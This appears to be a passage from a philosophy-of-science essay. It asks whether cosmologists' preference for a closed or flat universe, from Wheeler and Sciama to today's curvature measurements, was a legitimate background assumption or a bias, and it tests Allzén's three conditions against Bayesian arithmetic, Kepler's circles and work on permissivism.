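### Wheeler and Sciama

To judge whether someone held a preference open to revision, we can check whether they said in advance what would count against it, and whether they changed their mind when that turned up or protected the preference with new assumptions. This is easier than working out their probabilities from their notebooks.

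Wheeler's best-known remark on the subject looks bad by this standard. When his students asked about the density in class on 31 March 1953, he noted that closure was so fundamental to Mach's idea that, "in present state of knowledge", he would think of the "density value as having to yield precedence to Mach principle".

On a charitable reading, Wheeler was trusting a good theory over a bad measurement, as a physicist reasonably can. Astronomers knew the density very poorly, and only the year before, Walter Baade had announced that galaxies were about twice as far away as they had thought. This halved the estimated expansion rate and cut the critical density to a quarter. Wheeler's words "in present state of knowledge" suggest that a better measurement might have changed his mind.

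But he gave little indication of what would have changed his view. He kept it although his colleagues doubted it and the proof he was looking for never appeared. He also began to wonder whether the universe had to be closed in time as well as in space, or perhaps in time instead, which gave him another way to keep the idea. Antoniou and Fay point out that he first wrote that he was "worried" about how to state this condition, then crossed the word out and wrote "concerned".

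After a seminar he gave in about 1959, Wheeler listed the closure of the universe among the points that needed further examination. This counts in his favour, since a dogmatist would not have listed it. But in the passages that Antoniou and Fay quote, he never names a density that would have made him give up closure. His preference was probably open to revision formally, but much less so in practice.

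Sciama did better because he promised to recover his special density in a full theory of gravity, so his idea could fail. It failed in 1970, when Robert Gilman found that "many (and probably all)" of the standard expanding models that contain matter are acceptable by Mach's principle. Gilman assumed no cosmological constant and a pressure of matter between zero and its energy density, a range that includes both ordinary matter and radiation.

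Gilman's method uses a mathematical device called a Green's function to add up the influence of distant matter. Sciama explained in 1973 that this function adjusts to whatever density the universe has. He then stopped publishing on Mach's principle, and when he updated his cosmology textbook in 1993, he left out the two sections that had discussed it. His lingering hope for the flat model was consistent with being open to revision as long as he did not use it to choose between models.

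Others kept the conclusion after losing the support for it. In 1999 James Woodward and Thomas Mahood endorsed Sciama's original relation, which requires roughly the critical density. Supernova data suggested that there was too little matter to reach that density, so they cited Gilman's result that gravity can produce inertia at any density. Antoniou and Fay point out that this result undermines the relation Woodward and Mahood had endorsed.

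For Allzén, whether a constraint is defeasible depends on how scientists treat it, so much the same preference could be a legitimate constraint for Sciama and close to a dogma for Wheeler. The condition is therefore hard to apply to cosmologists as a group, or to someone whose preference has not yet been seriously challenged. The Princeton group of 1974 at least published the evidence against a dense universe alongside the evidence for it.

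### What became of Ω = 1

Alan Guth's 1981 proposal of inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion in the very early universe, gave a new justification for wanting a dense universe. The departure from flatness, Ω − 1, is proportional to 1/(a²H²), where a is the scale factor and H is the expansion rate. During inflation, H stays nearly constant while a grows exponentially. If a grows by a factor of e⁶⁰, a common estimate of the minimum, the departure shrinks by a factor of e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵². Almost any initial curvature would then be far too small to notice today.

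This reason for expecting Ω = 1 did not depend on Mach's principle, and it came with a mechanism, whereas Dicke had only been suspicious of a coincidence. Inflation predicts the total density. Most cosmologists in the 1980s assumed there was no cosmological constant, so they expected matter to supply all of it, but observers kept finding only enough matter for 10 to 30% of the critical density.

In 1985 Marc Davis, George Efstathiou, Carlos Frenk and Simon White used computer simulations to show how a universe of matter with Ω = 1 might look emptier than it is. If galaxies form only where matter is unusually dense, astronomers who count galaxies miss a lot of the matter between them. This idea, which cosmologists called biasing, protected the preference for Ω = 1, but it could also be tested, because a large enough region should contain the missing matter.

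In 1993 White and Frenk, now working with Julio Navarro and August Evrard, published a check that went against Ω = 1. A rich cluster of galaxies gathers its material from such a large region that it should contain ordinary and dark matter in about the same proportions as the whole universe. In the Coma cluster, ordinary matter made up roughly 15% of the mass. Calculations of how the lightest elements formed put ordinary matter at about 5% of the critical density. Together these imply that the density of all matter is

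Ω_m ≈ 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33

The team acknowledged that the calculations about the light elements might be wrong instead. Even so, White and Frenk had helped to show how Ω = 1 could still hold, and eight years later they published some of the best evidence that matter alone does not bring Ω to 1. This is a good example of the behaviour that Allzén's condition requires.

In the 1990s, cosmologists had to give up either flat space or the assumption that there is no cosmological constant. Anselmi, Carney and colleagues (2022), in *What is flat ΛCDM, and may we choose it?*, recall that some gave up flatness. With a matter density parameter of 0.3 and no cosmological constant, Ω_k would be 0.7, and some argued that space was likely to be curved, or that no one value of Ω_k had a better claim than the others. Others kept space flat by adding a cosmological constant of about 0.7.

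An open universe and a flat one with a cosmological constant led to different predictions, even though adding the constant to save flatness looks very much like a rescue. Gravity slows the expansion, and a positive cosmological constant speeds it up. Cosmologists measure the net slowing by Ω_m/2 − Ω_Λ, where Ω_Λ is the constant's share of the critical density. This is 0.15 for the open universe and −0.55 for the flat one, so the expansion should be slowing in the first and speeding up in the second.

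In 1998 two teams reported that distant supernovae were too faint for a universe that is slowing down. Saul Perlmutter's team summarised its result as roughly

0.8Ω_m − 0.6Ω_Λ ≈ −0.2

The open universe gives +0.24. If space is flat, Ω_Λ equals 1 − Ω_m, and the equation gives a matter density of about 0.29, close to the estimate from the clusters. From 2000, balloon experiments measured the typical size of the hot and cold spots in the cosmic microwave background (CMB). The spots are about one degree across, as expected if the total density is close to critical. In an open universe with Ω = 0.3, they would be about half that size.

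The hope that matter alone would reach the critical density had therefore failed, as had Dicke and Peebles's hope of avoiding a coincidence. Cosmologists still expected the total density to be close to critical, but the best reason was now inflation, which nobody had proposed when the wish for a closed universe first influenced the search for mass.

As a group, cosmologists passed the practical test reasonably well, though slowly. They dropped the claim about matter when several kinds of evidence went against it, and independent evidence soon supported the cosmological constant, which had allowed them to keep the claim of flatness.

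### Flatness as today's default

Cosmologists now usually set the curvature parameter, Ω_k, to exactly zero when they fit their standard model to data. Anselmi and colleagues object that this turns one possible value of a parameter into a separate model, "flat ΛCDM", and puts the burden of proof on anyone who suspects curvature. Inflation predicts flatness only in some versions and from some initial conditions, and they think physicists have a poor record of guessing in advance which are right. They accept that the curvature may well be small, but argue that this does not justify fixing it at zero.

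Fixing the curvature parameter Ω_k at zero amounts to giving flat space a prior probability of 1, so no data can count against it within that fit. But people can fix a parameter without being certain of its value, and many teams repeat their fits with the curvature free to vary. Whether flatness is a dogma for them depends on how seriously they take those results.

The strongest sign of a closed universe came from the Planck satellite. *Current data are consistent with flat spatial hypersurfaces* (2022) quotes the value from Planck's 2018 data on the CMB as

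Ω_k = −0.044, with errors of +0.018 and −0.015

This is 2.7 standard deviations (σ) from flat, and other analyses of the same data put it above 3σ. Two other measurements of the CMB disagreed. Data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and the WMAP satellite gave −0.001, and the South Pole Telescope gave 0.001, with errors of between 0.01 and 0.02. Combining Planck's data with measurements of how galaxies cluster and how gravity bends the CMB's light gives 0.0007 ± 0.0019, according to *Testing a Sign-Switch Cosmological Model with Curvature* (2026).

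Most cosmologists did not give up on a flat universe when Planck's data favored a closed one. This seems reasonable, because other instruments did not confirm the result, which is tied to a known anomaly in how gravity smears the pattern of the cosmic microwave background. The result still led to a large literature on whether the cause was real curvature or an error.

The newer hints favour an open universe instead. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between them, which DESI uses as a ruler. Forero-Sánchez, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, combined these maps with CMB data and found Ω_k = 0.0028 ± 0.0011, about 2.4σ above the flat value of zero. If space were flat and the errors well understood, a deviation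 this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 60 tries.

Together, DESI's and Planck's data favour an open universe, even though DESI's alone are consistent with flat space and Planck's alone lean towards closed space. This is probably because the two datasets imply different matter densities if space is assumed to be flat. Wang, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Do low-redshift observations open the doors to an open universe?*, report a density of about 0.317 from Planck and about 0.298 from DESI under that assumption. A fit that allows curvature to vary can reconcile them with a slightly open space.

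The result also depends on how the data are processed. In *Reanalyzing DESI DR1*, Chudaykin, Ivanov and Philcox (2025) found a 2.3σ preference for an open universe from a similar combination of data. This dropped to 1.9σ when they replaced Planck's 2018 likelihood, the statistical tool that compares the satellite's data to each model, with a newer one based on reprocessed maps. They concluded that the preference could well be a statistical fluctuation.

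Whether the data favor an open universe also depends on what the model assumes about dark energy. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* finds a 2.2σ preference for an open universe if dark energy is a cosmological constant, but less than 1σ if dark energy can change over time. Wu (2026), in *The open-Universe signal*, reaches a similar conclusion without the CMB. Galaxies, supernovae and other distance measurements give Ω_k = 0.049 ± 0.037 in the standard model, but the preference disappears in models with more flexible dark energy, which also fit better. Wu therefore calls the signal an artifact of a model that is too rigid.

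A test from September 2026 makes that explanation less certain. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* uses no CMB data and assumes no particular form of dark energy, only that the expansion rate changes smoothly. It compares the distances to supernovae with the distances that the expansion history would imply in flat space. Three supernova collections give Ω_k values of 0.22, 0.26 and 0.33, roughly 2σ from flat and in some cases nearly 3σ.

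All three results use the same DESI data, so they are not independent confirmations. The preference also weakens when the nearby supernovae are left out, to −0.085 for one collection. The three results give little support to the other DESI result, since they agree with it on little beyond the sign of the curvature. Their values are around 100 times larger than 0.0028, so if that figure is right, their error is almost as large as it would be if space were flat.

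Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of data can matter. DESI and supernovae together favour an open universe at about 2σ. Adding the angular size of the CMB's pattern raises the significance above 3σ, and above 5σ for one collection of supernovae. Also adding an estimate of the amount of ordinary matter, based on the lightest elements, lowers it to below 2σ. Someone who wanted an open universe could quote the first two results and leave out the third.

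### How the prior changes the verdict

Two people can accept the same measurement of Ω_k and still disagree about whether it is evidence for curvature. To compare flat space with curved space, one has to average how well curved space fits the data over all the values of Ω_k that it allows. If W is the width of that range and each value in it is equally likely, then the Bayes factor for flat space over curved space is about

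W e^(−x²/2) / (2.5σ)

where σ is the error of the measurement and x is how many errors it lies from zero. Doubling the range doubles the support for flat space, because the curved hypothesis then spreads its bets over more values that turn out to be wrong.

*Cosmological model selection* gives a simple example in which the total Ω could be anywhere between 0.1 and 2. If a measurement with an error of 0.015 comes out very close to 1, flat space is favoured by about 50 to 1. If the measurement had been 1.045 instead, 3σ from flat, the same formula would favour curved space by less than 2 to 1, even though many people would call that strong evidence for curvature.

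The choice of range makes even more difference to the DESI result. Treating 0.0028 ± 0.0011 as a simple bell curve gives these Bayes factors:

| Values of Ω_k that curved space allows | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1, all equally likely | 28 for flat |
| −0.3 to 0.3, all equally likely | 9 for flat |
| −0.01 to 0.01, all equally likely | 3.5 for curved |
| 0.00001 to 1 in size, every power of ten equally likely, open or closed | 1.6 for curved |

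Wang and colleagues used the first range to estimate the curvature, and the DESI collaboration used the second. The choice hardly affects their estimates, since the data rule out most of either range. But if they had used those ranges to decide between flat and curved space, the same data would have favoured flatness three times as strongly with the first range as with the second.

*How flat can you get?* (2009) points out that giving every value of Ω_k the same chance favours strongly curved universes, though it may sound neutral. The radius of curvature is c/H divided by the square root of |Ω_k|. If |Ω_k| is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is a 99% chance that the radius is less than ten times c/H. The alternative is to treat every power of ten in |Ω_k| as equally likely, as in the last row of the table. This also treats different lengths of inflation as equally likely,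 because each extra stretch of inflation divides the curvature by the same factor. It needs a lower limit, though, and the one in the table is partly arbitrary.

A cosmologist attached to flat space can defend it without giving it a prior of 1. If she allows a very wide range of curvatures in the curved model, even a 3σ deviation from flatness may do little to change her mind. Someone who hopes for curvature can choose a narrow range around the measured value. The best protection against both is to choose the range, and give reasons for it, before seeing the data.

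Cosmologists also disagree about what a slightly open universe would mean for inflation. Wang and colleagues say that any departure from flatness would be a failure of the simplest inflationary models, although theorists can adjust others to produce open or closed universes. *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy* (2026) argues instead that an Ω_k of about 0.003 would help reconcile the simplest models with the data.

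A curvature of 0.003 would require inflation to have stopped at about the right time. If space had grown by another factor of e (about 2.7), the curvature would be about seven times smaller, at 0.0004. Theorists may be able to explain the timing, but if they count both 0 and 0.003 as successes for inflation, measuring the curvature no longer tests the theory very well. They could make it a better test by saying now which values of Ω_k would count against inflation.

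## Whether such constraints let in unsupported bias

Suppose an astronomer and a cosmologist in 1974 agree on every measurement of galaxies and clusters, and on how strongly the measurements favour halos of unseen matter. The cosmologist is still more confident in halos because she already expected a closed universe. Her extra confidence is justified only if she had a good reason to expect one. Calling her expectation a background assumption doesn't justify it, and may hide the problem, since readers of her conclusion will check the data but not what she believed beforehand.

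Allzén says a strength of his account is that it represents the two groups "without treating either side as biased". But a prior can represent any opinion, even an unfounded one. A gambler who is sure that his lucky number will come up also has a prior, and he may calculate correctly from it. Allzén therefore has to rely on his three conditions to clear the cosmologists of bias. These are independent motivation, a record of joining separate phenomena into a supported framework, and openness to revision.

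### How much the preference is worth

The invented priors in Allzén's December draft illustrate the size of the problem. The astronomer's 0.15 and the cosmologist's 0.40 are odds of about 0.18 and 0.67, so the cosmologist's preference raises the odds as much as evidence with a Bayes factor of 3.8 would. On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's well-known scale, a factor between about 3.2 and 10 is "substantial". In the toy model of heavy and light halos, each of the two galaxy findings has a Bayes factor of 2, so the preference raises the odds almost as much as both findings together.

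The preference has to be much stronger than that if it is a reason to expect a dense universe, because a dense universe makes halos more likely without guaranteeing them. Suppose again that halos have a 50% chance of existing if the universe reaches the critical density and a 10% chance if it does not. Someone whose prior for halos is 0.15 is then 12.5% sure that the universe is that dense, and someone whose prior is 0.40 is 75% sure. Their odds on a dense universe differ by a factor of 21. Allzén can't say that Mach's principle was evidence of this strength, because he denies that the preference worked as evidence at all.

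The real effect may have been far smaller. If the cosmologist's prior had been 0.20, the factor would be 1.4, and few people would object. But Allzén's three conditions cover whether a preference may affect an assessment and set no limit on how much. A cosmologist whose preference met them could use it to justify either a prior of 0.20 or one of 0.90.

### Counting the preference twice

A preference can also affect which findings a scientist is willing to connect. In the toy model, linking the orbital speeds to the mass missing from clusters raises their joint Bayes factor from 4 to 6.56. On Allzén's account, the preference for a closed universe raised the cosmologists' prior for extra mass and also made them "correspondingly more willing" to treat the link as well motivated.

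| Who is judging | Findings unconnected | Findings linked |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomer (prior 0.15) | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Cosmologist (prior 0.40) | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The cosmologist's final odds are 3.8 times the astronomer's if both accept the link or both reject it, and 6.2 times the astronomer's if only the cosmologist accepts it.

Whether the cosmologist is counting her preference twice depends on why she accepts the link. The link holds if the mass missing from clusters lies around the galaxies, and fails if it is spread out between them. If s is her confidence that the mass lies around the galaxies, assuming that halos exist, the joint Bayes factor is 4 + 2.56s, or 5.28 if she thinks the two cases equally likely. Measurements of satellite galaxies and galaxy pairs are relevant to s, but the shape of space is not, because a closed universe needs the same total mass wherever it lies. She is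 using further evidence if she raises s because the satellites and pairs gave consistent masses, but she is counting her preference twice if she raises it because she wants the masses to add up to a closed universe. She can guard against this by choosing s, and giving her reasons, before she works out what it implies for the density of the universe.

### A preference for endless space

One way to test the conditions is to apply them to the opposite preference. Gott and colleagues opened their 1974 paper for an open universe with a passage from the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that the universe has "no end" in any direction. Their case rested on measurements, which count as evidence whatever anyone prefers. But suppose a cosmologist of the time wanted space to be infinite for Lucretius's reasons, and let this lower her prior for halos.

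She would have had an independent reason for her preference. Lucretius argued that if space had an edge, someone could stand there and throw a spear. Either the spear would fly on or something would stop it, so there would be something beyond the edge either way. This does not rule out a closed universe, which has no edge, but Wheeler's argument also had gaps. She could also state her preference within general relativity, where open models had been available since 1924.

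After the work of Gott and his colleagues, an open universe arguably had a better record of connecting phenomena than a closed one. They used the amount of deuterium between the stars to estimate the density of ordinary matter. At that density, the big bang would have turned about 24% of the matter into helium. That amount of helium implied that the oldest star clusters were about 15 billion years old, which agreed with the ages of radioactive elements. The age and the density together gave an expansion rate of 60 kilometres per second per megaparsec. They predicted a range of 49 to 65, and the two most recent measurements at the time, 55 and 60, fell within it. Today's measurements are higher, at roughly 67 to 74.

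They were also more willing to change their minds than most supporters of a closed universe. They called the objections to a closed universe "formidable but not fatal", and in 1975 two of them, James Gunn and Beatrice Tinsley, argued in *Nature* that the most plausible models were closed, had a positive cosmological constant and would expand forever.

Whether the two preferences meet the record condition depends on how strictly one reads it. If a preference may count the successes of relativistic cosmology as a whole, both meet it. If a preference needs successes of its own, the one for a closed universe fails, and the one for endless space had few successes before 1974 either. It is hard to find a reading that admits the preference for a closed universe and excludes its opposite.

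The universe either reaches the critical density or does not, so one of the two preferences is right and the other is wrong. If both pass, passing gives no reason to favour either, because it is as probable for the false preference as for the true one. Its Bayes factor is therefore 1, not the 3.8 by which the cosmologist wanted to multiply her odds.

The test does not rule out every non-empirical constraint. In 1970 the astronomer Gérard de Vaucouleurs argued that matter might be clumped on every scale, however large, which would contradict the cosmological principle. By then the principle had helped explain the expansion of the universe and the uniform microwave background, and models with endless clumping had no comparable success. When a constraint passes and its opposite fails, that is some reason to trust the constraint.

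### Perfect circles

Allzén's conditions can also admit a preference for a false assumption. From antiquity until the early seventeenth century, nearly all European and Islamic astronomers assumed that the planets move at constant speed in circles or combinations of circles. Aristotle had given them a reason that did not depend on planetary data. He thought the heavens consist of a special element that naturally moves in circles, just as earth naturally falls. In the second century Ptolemy used circles to build a single framework for the sun, moon and planets, and astronomers used it and models derived from it to predict positions and eclipses for some 1,400 years.

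Some astronomers were more open to revision than others. To fit the changing speeds of the planets, Ptolemy introduced the equant, a point away from the centre of a planet's circle from which its motion would look steady. The planet's speed along the circle therefore varied. Copernicus disliked the equant so much that he built a new system partly to replace it. Johannes Kepler also began with circles, but gave them up when his best circular orbit for Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Kepler's use of circles in 1600 thus met all three conditions as well as almost any constraint could.

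The record was so good because circles are nearly right. The orbit of Mars is an ellipse with an eccentricity e of 0.093, and is only 0.4% narrower than it is long. Mars's speed varies by about 20%, but the equant accounts for most of that. With the equant in the best position, the remaining error in the planet's direction from the sun is at most about e²/4 radians, or 7.5 minutes of arc. Ancient observations were accurate to perhaps 10 minutes, so they could not have revealed this error, but Brahe's were several times more accurate.

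The long record supported circular orbits only to the accuracy at which anyone had tested them. Kepler's predecessors had no evidence that the orbits were exactly circular, and Copernicus had no evidence that favored constant speed over the equant.

Another reason to discount the record is that mathematicians later proved that enough uniform circular motions, added together, can reproduce any smooth repeating path as closely as one likes. An astronomer who allows any number of circles therefore rules out hardly any orbits, so fitting the planets with circles is little evidence that they really move that way. Allzén's condition would be stronger if he required a record of successes in cases where the constraint could have failed. The cosmological principle would still meet this condition, because the microwave background could have turned out uneven.

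None of this makes Kepler biased for starting with circles. He inherited a successful assumption, used it, and dropped it when the data contradicted it. Meeting the conditions is good evidence that someone has behaved responsibly, which matters if they are accused of wishful thinking, but it is much weaker evidence that their assumption is true.

### One body of evidence, two verdicts

Allzén could reply that he only wanted to show that both groups were reasonable. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Roger White (2005) argues for uniqueness, the view that any body of evidence allows only one rational attitude towards a claim. Schoenfield (2014) defends the opposing view, permissivism, in *Permission to Believe*.

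White's main argument is that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose the evidence allows a scientist either to believe in halos or to disbelieve in them. She could then take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, and either belief would be rational. Studying the evidence seems clearly better, but White thinks a permissivist can't explain why.

Schoenfield replies that people assess evidence by their own epistemic standards, roughly the ways of weighing evidence that they expect to lead them to the truth. A scientist refuses the pill because it might leave her with a belief that conflicts with her standards, or give her different standards, which she now trusts less. She can still admit that a colleague with other standards is rational. Schoenfield also thinks uniqueness demands too much precision. If it were true, there would have to be an exact number of black ravens,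 such as 28, that a person must see before she could rationally believe that all ravens are black. For halos in 1974, there would have to be one correct prior, and no known rule of reasoning determines whether it was 0.15, 0.40 or something in between.

A defender of uniqueness could explain the disagreement between the astronomers and cosmologists in two ways. The two groups may have had different evidence, because the cosmologists knew more about how gravity gathers matter into galaxies, which was an argument for a high density. In that case both groups could be rational, and a philosophical preference for a closed universe had nothing to do with their disagreement. If they had the same evidence, at least one group was making a mistake. Schoenfield doubts that small differences in evidence explain every disagreement. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, for example,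 have mostly read the same books and papers.

In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Jackson and LaFore offer a version of permissivism that suits Allzén well. They distinguish the claim that evidence alone sometimes doesn't settle which attitude is rational from the much stronger claim that everything relevant together sometimes doesn't settle it. A permissivist needs only the weaker claim. The evidence and a scientist's auxiliary assumptions might together always settle what she should think, in which case the astronomer and the cosmologist each had only one rational verdict, and the two verdicts differed. This doesn't remove the worry about unsupported bias, because a verdict that follows from an unsupported assumption is still unsupported.

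Epistemic standards, as Schoenfield describes them, do not obviously include a preference for a closed universe. The astronomers' demand for strong evidence before accepting a new kind of matter fits her account well, because it is a way of weighing evidence. Expecting the universe to contain a certain amount of matter is instead an opinion about the universe. A Bayesian can count any prior as part of someone's standards, but permissivists accept only that several sets of standards are rational, not that all are. Showing that a prior favouring closure is rational therefore requires an argument beyond permissivism itself.

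Schoenfield's paper bears more directly on Wheeler's students, some of whom presumably expected a closed universe because of where they had studied. She considers two principles for deciding whether a student who realises this should lose confidence. On the first, people should lose confidence if, setting aside their reasoning on the question, there is a significant chance that their belief is irrational. On the second, they should lose confidence if there is a significant chance that it is false. Schoenfield accepts the first and rejects the second, because the second would require people to give up their beliefs whenever the evidence permits opposite conclusions. If believing in a closed universe and believing in an open one were both rational, Wheeler's student could keep her belief, since she would have ended up with a rational one wherever she had studied.

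This is consistent, but it is unlikely to satisfy a scientist, who wants to know what the universe is like and not only whether she may keep her beliefs. Schoenfield allows that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. Anyone who uses the student's conclusion without sharing her standards is in that neutral position.

Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, start from a similar concern. They accept that White's arguments may show only that a single person can't choose freely between two verdicts, and they aim to show that different people can't rationally reach different verdicts from the same evidence either. They argue that uniqueness best explains why it is valuable to promote rationality in others. If rational people draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, one person can safely rely on another's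 work. On a permissive view, an astronomer told in 1974 that halos probably exist would have to find out how much that judgment depended on Mach's ideas before relying on it.

Scientists can solve much of this practical problem without settling the philosophical one. A cosmologist can report the Bayes factor separately from her prior and state which links between findings the Bayes factor assumes. Other astronomers can then combine it with their own priors. The 1974 papers came fairly close to this by publishing mass estimates that readers could use whatever they thought about the shape of space.

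### Criticism from people who do not share the belief

Helen Longino's answer to the worry is that no scientist can avoid it alone. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she argued that the background beliefs linking data to hypotheses can carry values and preferences that the people who hold them do not notice. Telling each scientist to set her preferences aside is therefore of little use. What makes the result objective, to a greater or lesser degree, is criticism from people with different background beliefs. Longino set out four conditions, which she later revised slightly:

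1. The community has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Its members respond to criticism, so that their beliefs change over time as a result.
3. They share some public standards that critics can appeal to.
4. They treat one another as intellectual equals. In her later version this equality is "tempered", so a community may give more weight to people with relevant expertise but may not dismiss anyone because of their social position.

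A paragraph in the 1974 paper by Gott and colleagues is a small example of how this can work. Bruce Partridge had compared a microwave source radiating into open space with one radiating into a perfect absorber, and found that the source lost energy at the same rate, to one part in 10⁸. On Wheeler and Feynman's theory, in which all light needs an absorber, Partridge took this to suggest that the universe will eventually absorb all the radiation, which a closed universe would do but an open one would not. Gott and his colleagues pointed out that, on the same theory, complete absorption in the past is enough to explain the result. The microwave background shows that the early universe was opaque, so the experiment gave "absolutely no information" about whether space is closed. Using a theory that Partridge accepted as the standard, they showed that his conclusion depended on assuming that the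 absorption had to happen in the future.

Criticism of this kind depends on somebody disagreeing. In 1974 the supporters of open and closed universes mostly assumed that there was no cosmological constant. Gott and his colleagues did too, but they also worked out what would follow without that assumption. Their low density of matter then no longer implied an open universe, since space could have positive, zero or negative curvature. The data allowed the constant's share of the critical density to be anything from −2 to 1, a range that easily includes today's value of about 0.69. If everyone in a community had taken the constant to be zero, the community could have met all four of Longino's conditions and still missed the possibility that it wasn't.

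It is also hard to say which critics deserve an answer. Scientists can't reply to everyone who writes to them about gravity, but a community that decides for itself which critics are competent can easily exclude the ones it most needs. In *Coming of Age in a Low-Density Universe*, Peter Coles (telescoper, 2024) recalls that when he and George Ellis argued for a low density of matter in 1994, some people called him a "crank", though others thought they were "pushing at an open door". The standard model then had matter at the critical density. Their argument about matter proved correct, although they did not predict dark energy. *Nature* had published their review, so they could make their criticism in print. One participant's memory is weak evidence about a whole field, but it shows how a community can publish its critics and still discourage others from joining them.

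Longino's conditions are also about communities, and do not tell an individual cosmologist how confident to be in halos before the critics have finished.

### Values that decide the answer in advance

In 2004 Elizabeth Anderson proposed a test that an individual can apply. She argued that moral and political values may guide social science as long as they do not drive it to a predetermined conclusion. Her main example was research on divorce. Researchers who assume that divorce is a trauma may ask families only about harm, and will then find only harm. Abigail Stewart and her colleagues expected that divorce could bring benefits too, so they designed a study that could detect both. Their values influenced their questions, but the families' answers could still have disappointed them.

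The same test applies to a preference for a closed universe, though this is not a moral value. Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil pass it because they hoped for a just-closed universe and used methods that could have given almost any mass, yet found a fifth of the density they hoped for. Wheeler does worse, at least in 1953, if he meant that Mach's principle should take precedence over any measured density.

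Anderson's test detects when a conclusion was fixed in advance, but it can miss bias that only makes a conclusion more likely. Suppose a researcher has 20 measurements, of which 10 favour her hypothesis and 10 go against it. She rechecks only the unfavourable ones and finds reasons to drop three, so she reports 10 for and 7 against. She is biased, even though she did not decide the result in advance. The measurements could have come out 3 for and 17 against, and then no amount of rechecking would have saved her hypothesis. A prior that multiplies the odds by 3.8 for no good reason passes the test in the same way.

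One could repair the test by requiring that a preference not make its favoured conclusion easier to reach than the evidence warrants. But applying this requirement means knowing what the evidence warrants, and the astronomers and cosmologists disagreed about that.

### Whether the astronomers were the critics

In the 1970s, astronomers such as Burbidge did much of what Longino asks of critics, and their doubts led to further observations. In 1978, as Allzén notes, Rubin and her colleagues reported that rotation speeds in bright spirals stay level as far as 50 kiloparsecs from the centre, well beyond the Princeton rotation data. They wrote that the result "take[s] on added importance" because of the two papers on halos. Her group later found that speeds in faint spirals tend to keep rising with distance, although an eminent astronomer had told her they would fall.

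But most of this criticism was about the measurements and the inference to halos. Few of the astronomers seem to have asked why anyone should expect a closed universe. They could reject the halos without discussing Mach. The people who examined that expectation were largely relativists and cosmologists. Weyl, Sciama and Gilman examined Mach's principle, and Gott and his colleagues examined the density. The two groups overlapped, since Gunn and Tinsley were both astronomers and cosmologists.

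The cosmologists were in turn well placed to question the astronomers' wish to avoid dark matter. On Longino's view, that wish is no reason to discount the astronomers' criticism, since she expects critics to have commitments too. But the two groups could correct each other only where their preferences differed, and both preferred to leave out the cosmological constant.

The halo hypothesis faced serious criticism in the 1970s and became much better supported as a result. The closure preference faced less criticism from astronomers, but the halo hypothesis held up without support from that preference.

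### Criteria for the criteria

Anyone who proposes conditions for a good background assumption has to make further assumptions. Allzén assumes that past success in unifying phenomena indicates future reliability, Longino assumes that open criticism tends to expose errors, and White assumes that evidence points in one direction. A critic can ask what supports these assumptions, and can ask the same about any answer.

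Fauriat (2026) gives a general form of this argument in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, whose prose he says a language model generated. Any procedure for checking whether a set of assumptions is adequate has to check a finite list of things that someone chose. The procedure therefore depends on assumptions of the same kind as those it was meant to check. He concludes that no formal method can make the choice of assumptions for us, but not that all assumptions are equally good. The argument descends from David Hume, who pointed out in the eighteenth century that any attempt to prove from past experience that the future will resemble the past assumes what it is meant to prove.

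Schoenfield uses the regress to defend permissivism. She concedes that scientists have no independent reason to trust their own standards, but adds that defenders of uniqueness are in the same position. Someone who claims that her standards are the only rational ones can't prove this without relying on them, so demanding independent proof would make everyone a sceptic.

The regress counts against one version of the worry about bias. A critic who says that scientists may use no assumption without evidence is making an assumption for which there could hardly be evidence. But a supporter of closure cannot use the regress to answer a more moderate critic. The need to start somewhere is no reason to start with a closed universe, since someone who wanted an open one, or perfect circles, could give the same excuse.

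Judged by their own standards, Allzén's conditions are open to revision, because he presents them as a suggestion. Their independence is less clear, because he introduced them while defending the cosmologists, though philosophers had valued independent support and openness to criticism long before. As a set, the conditions have no record of success yet, and by his own classification they are a heuristic for now. Philosophers can give them a record only by testing them on cases whose outcome is known. One such case, Kepler's circles, suggests counting only the successes that an assumption could have failed to achieve.
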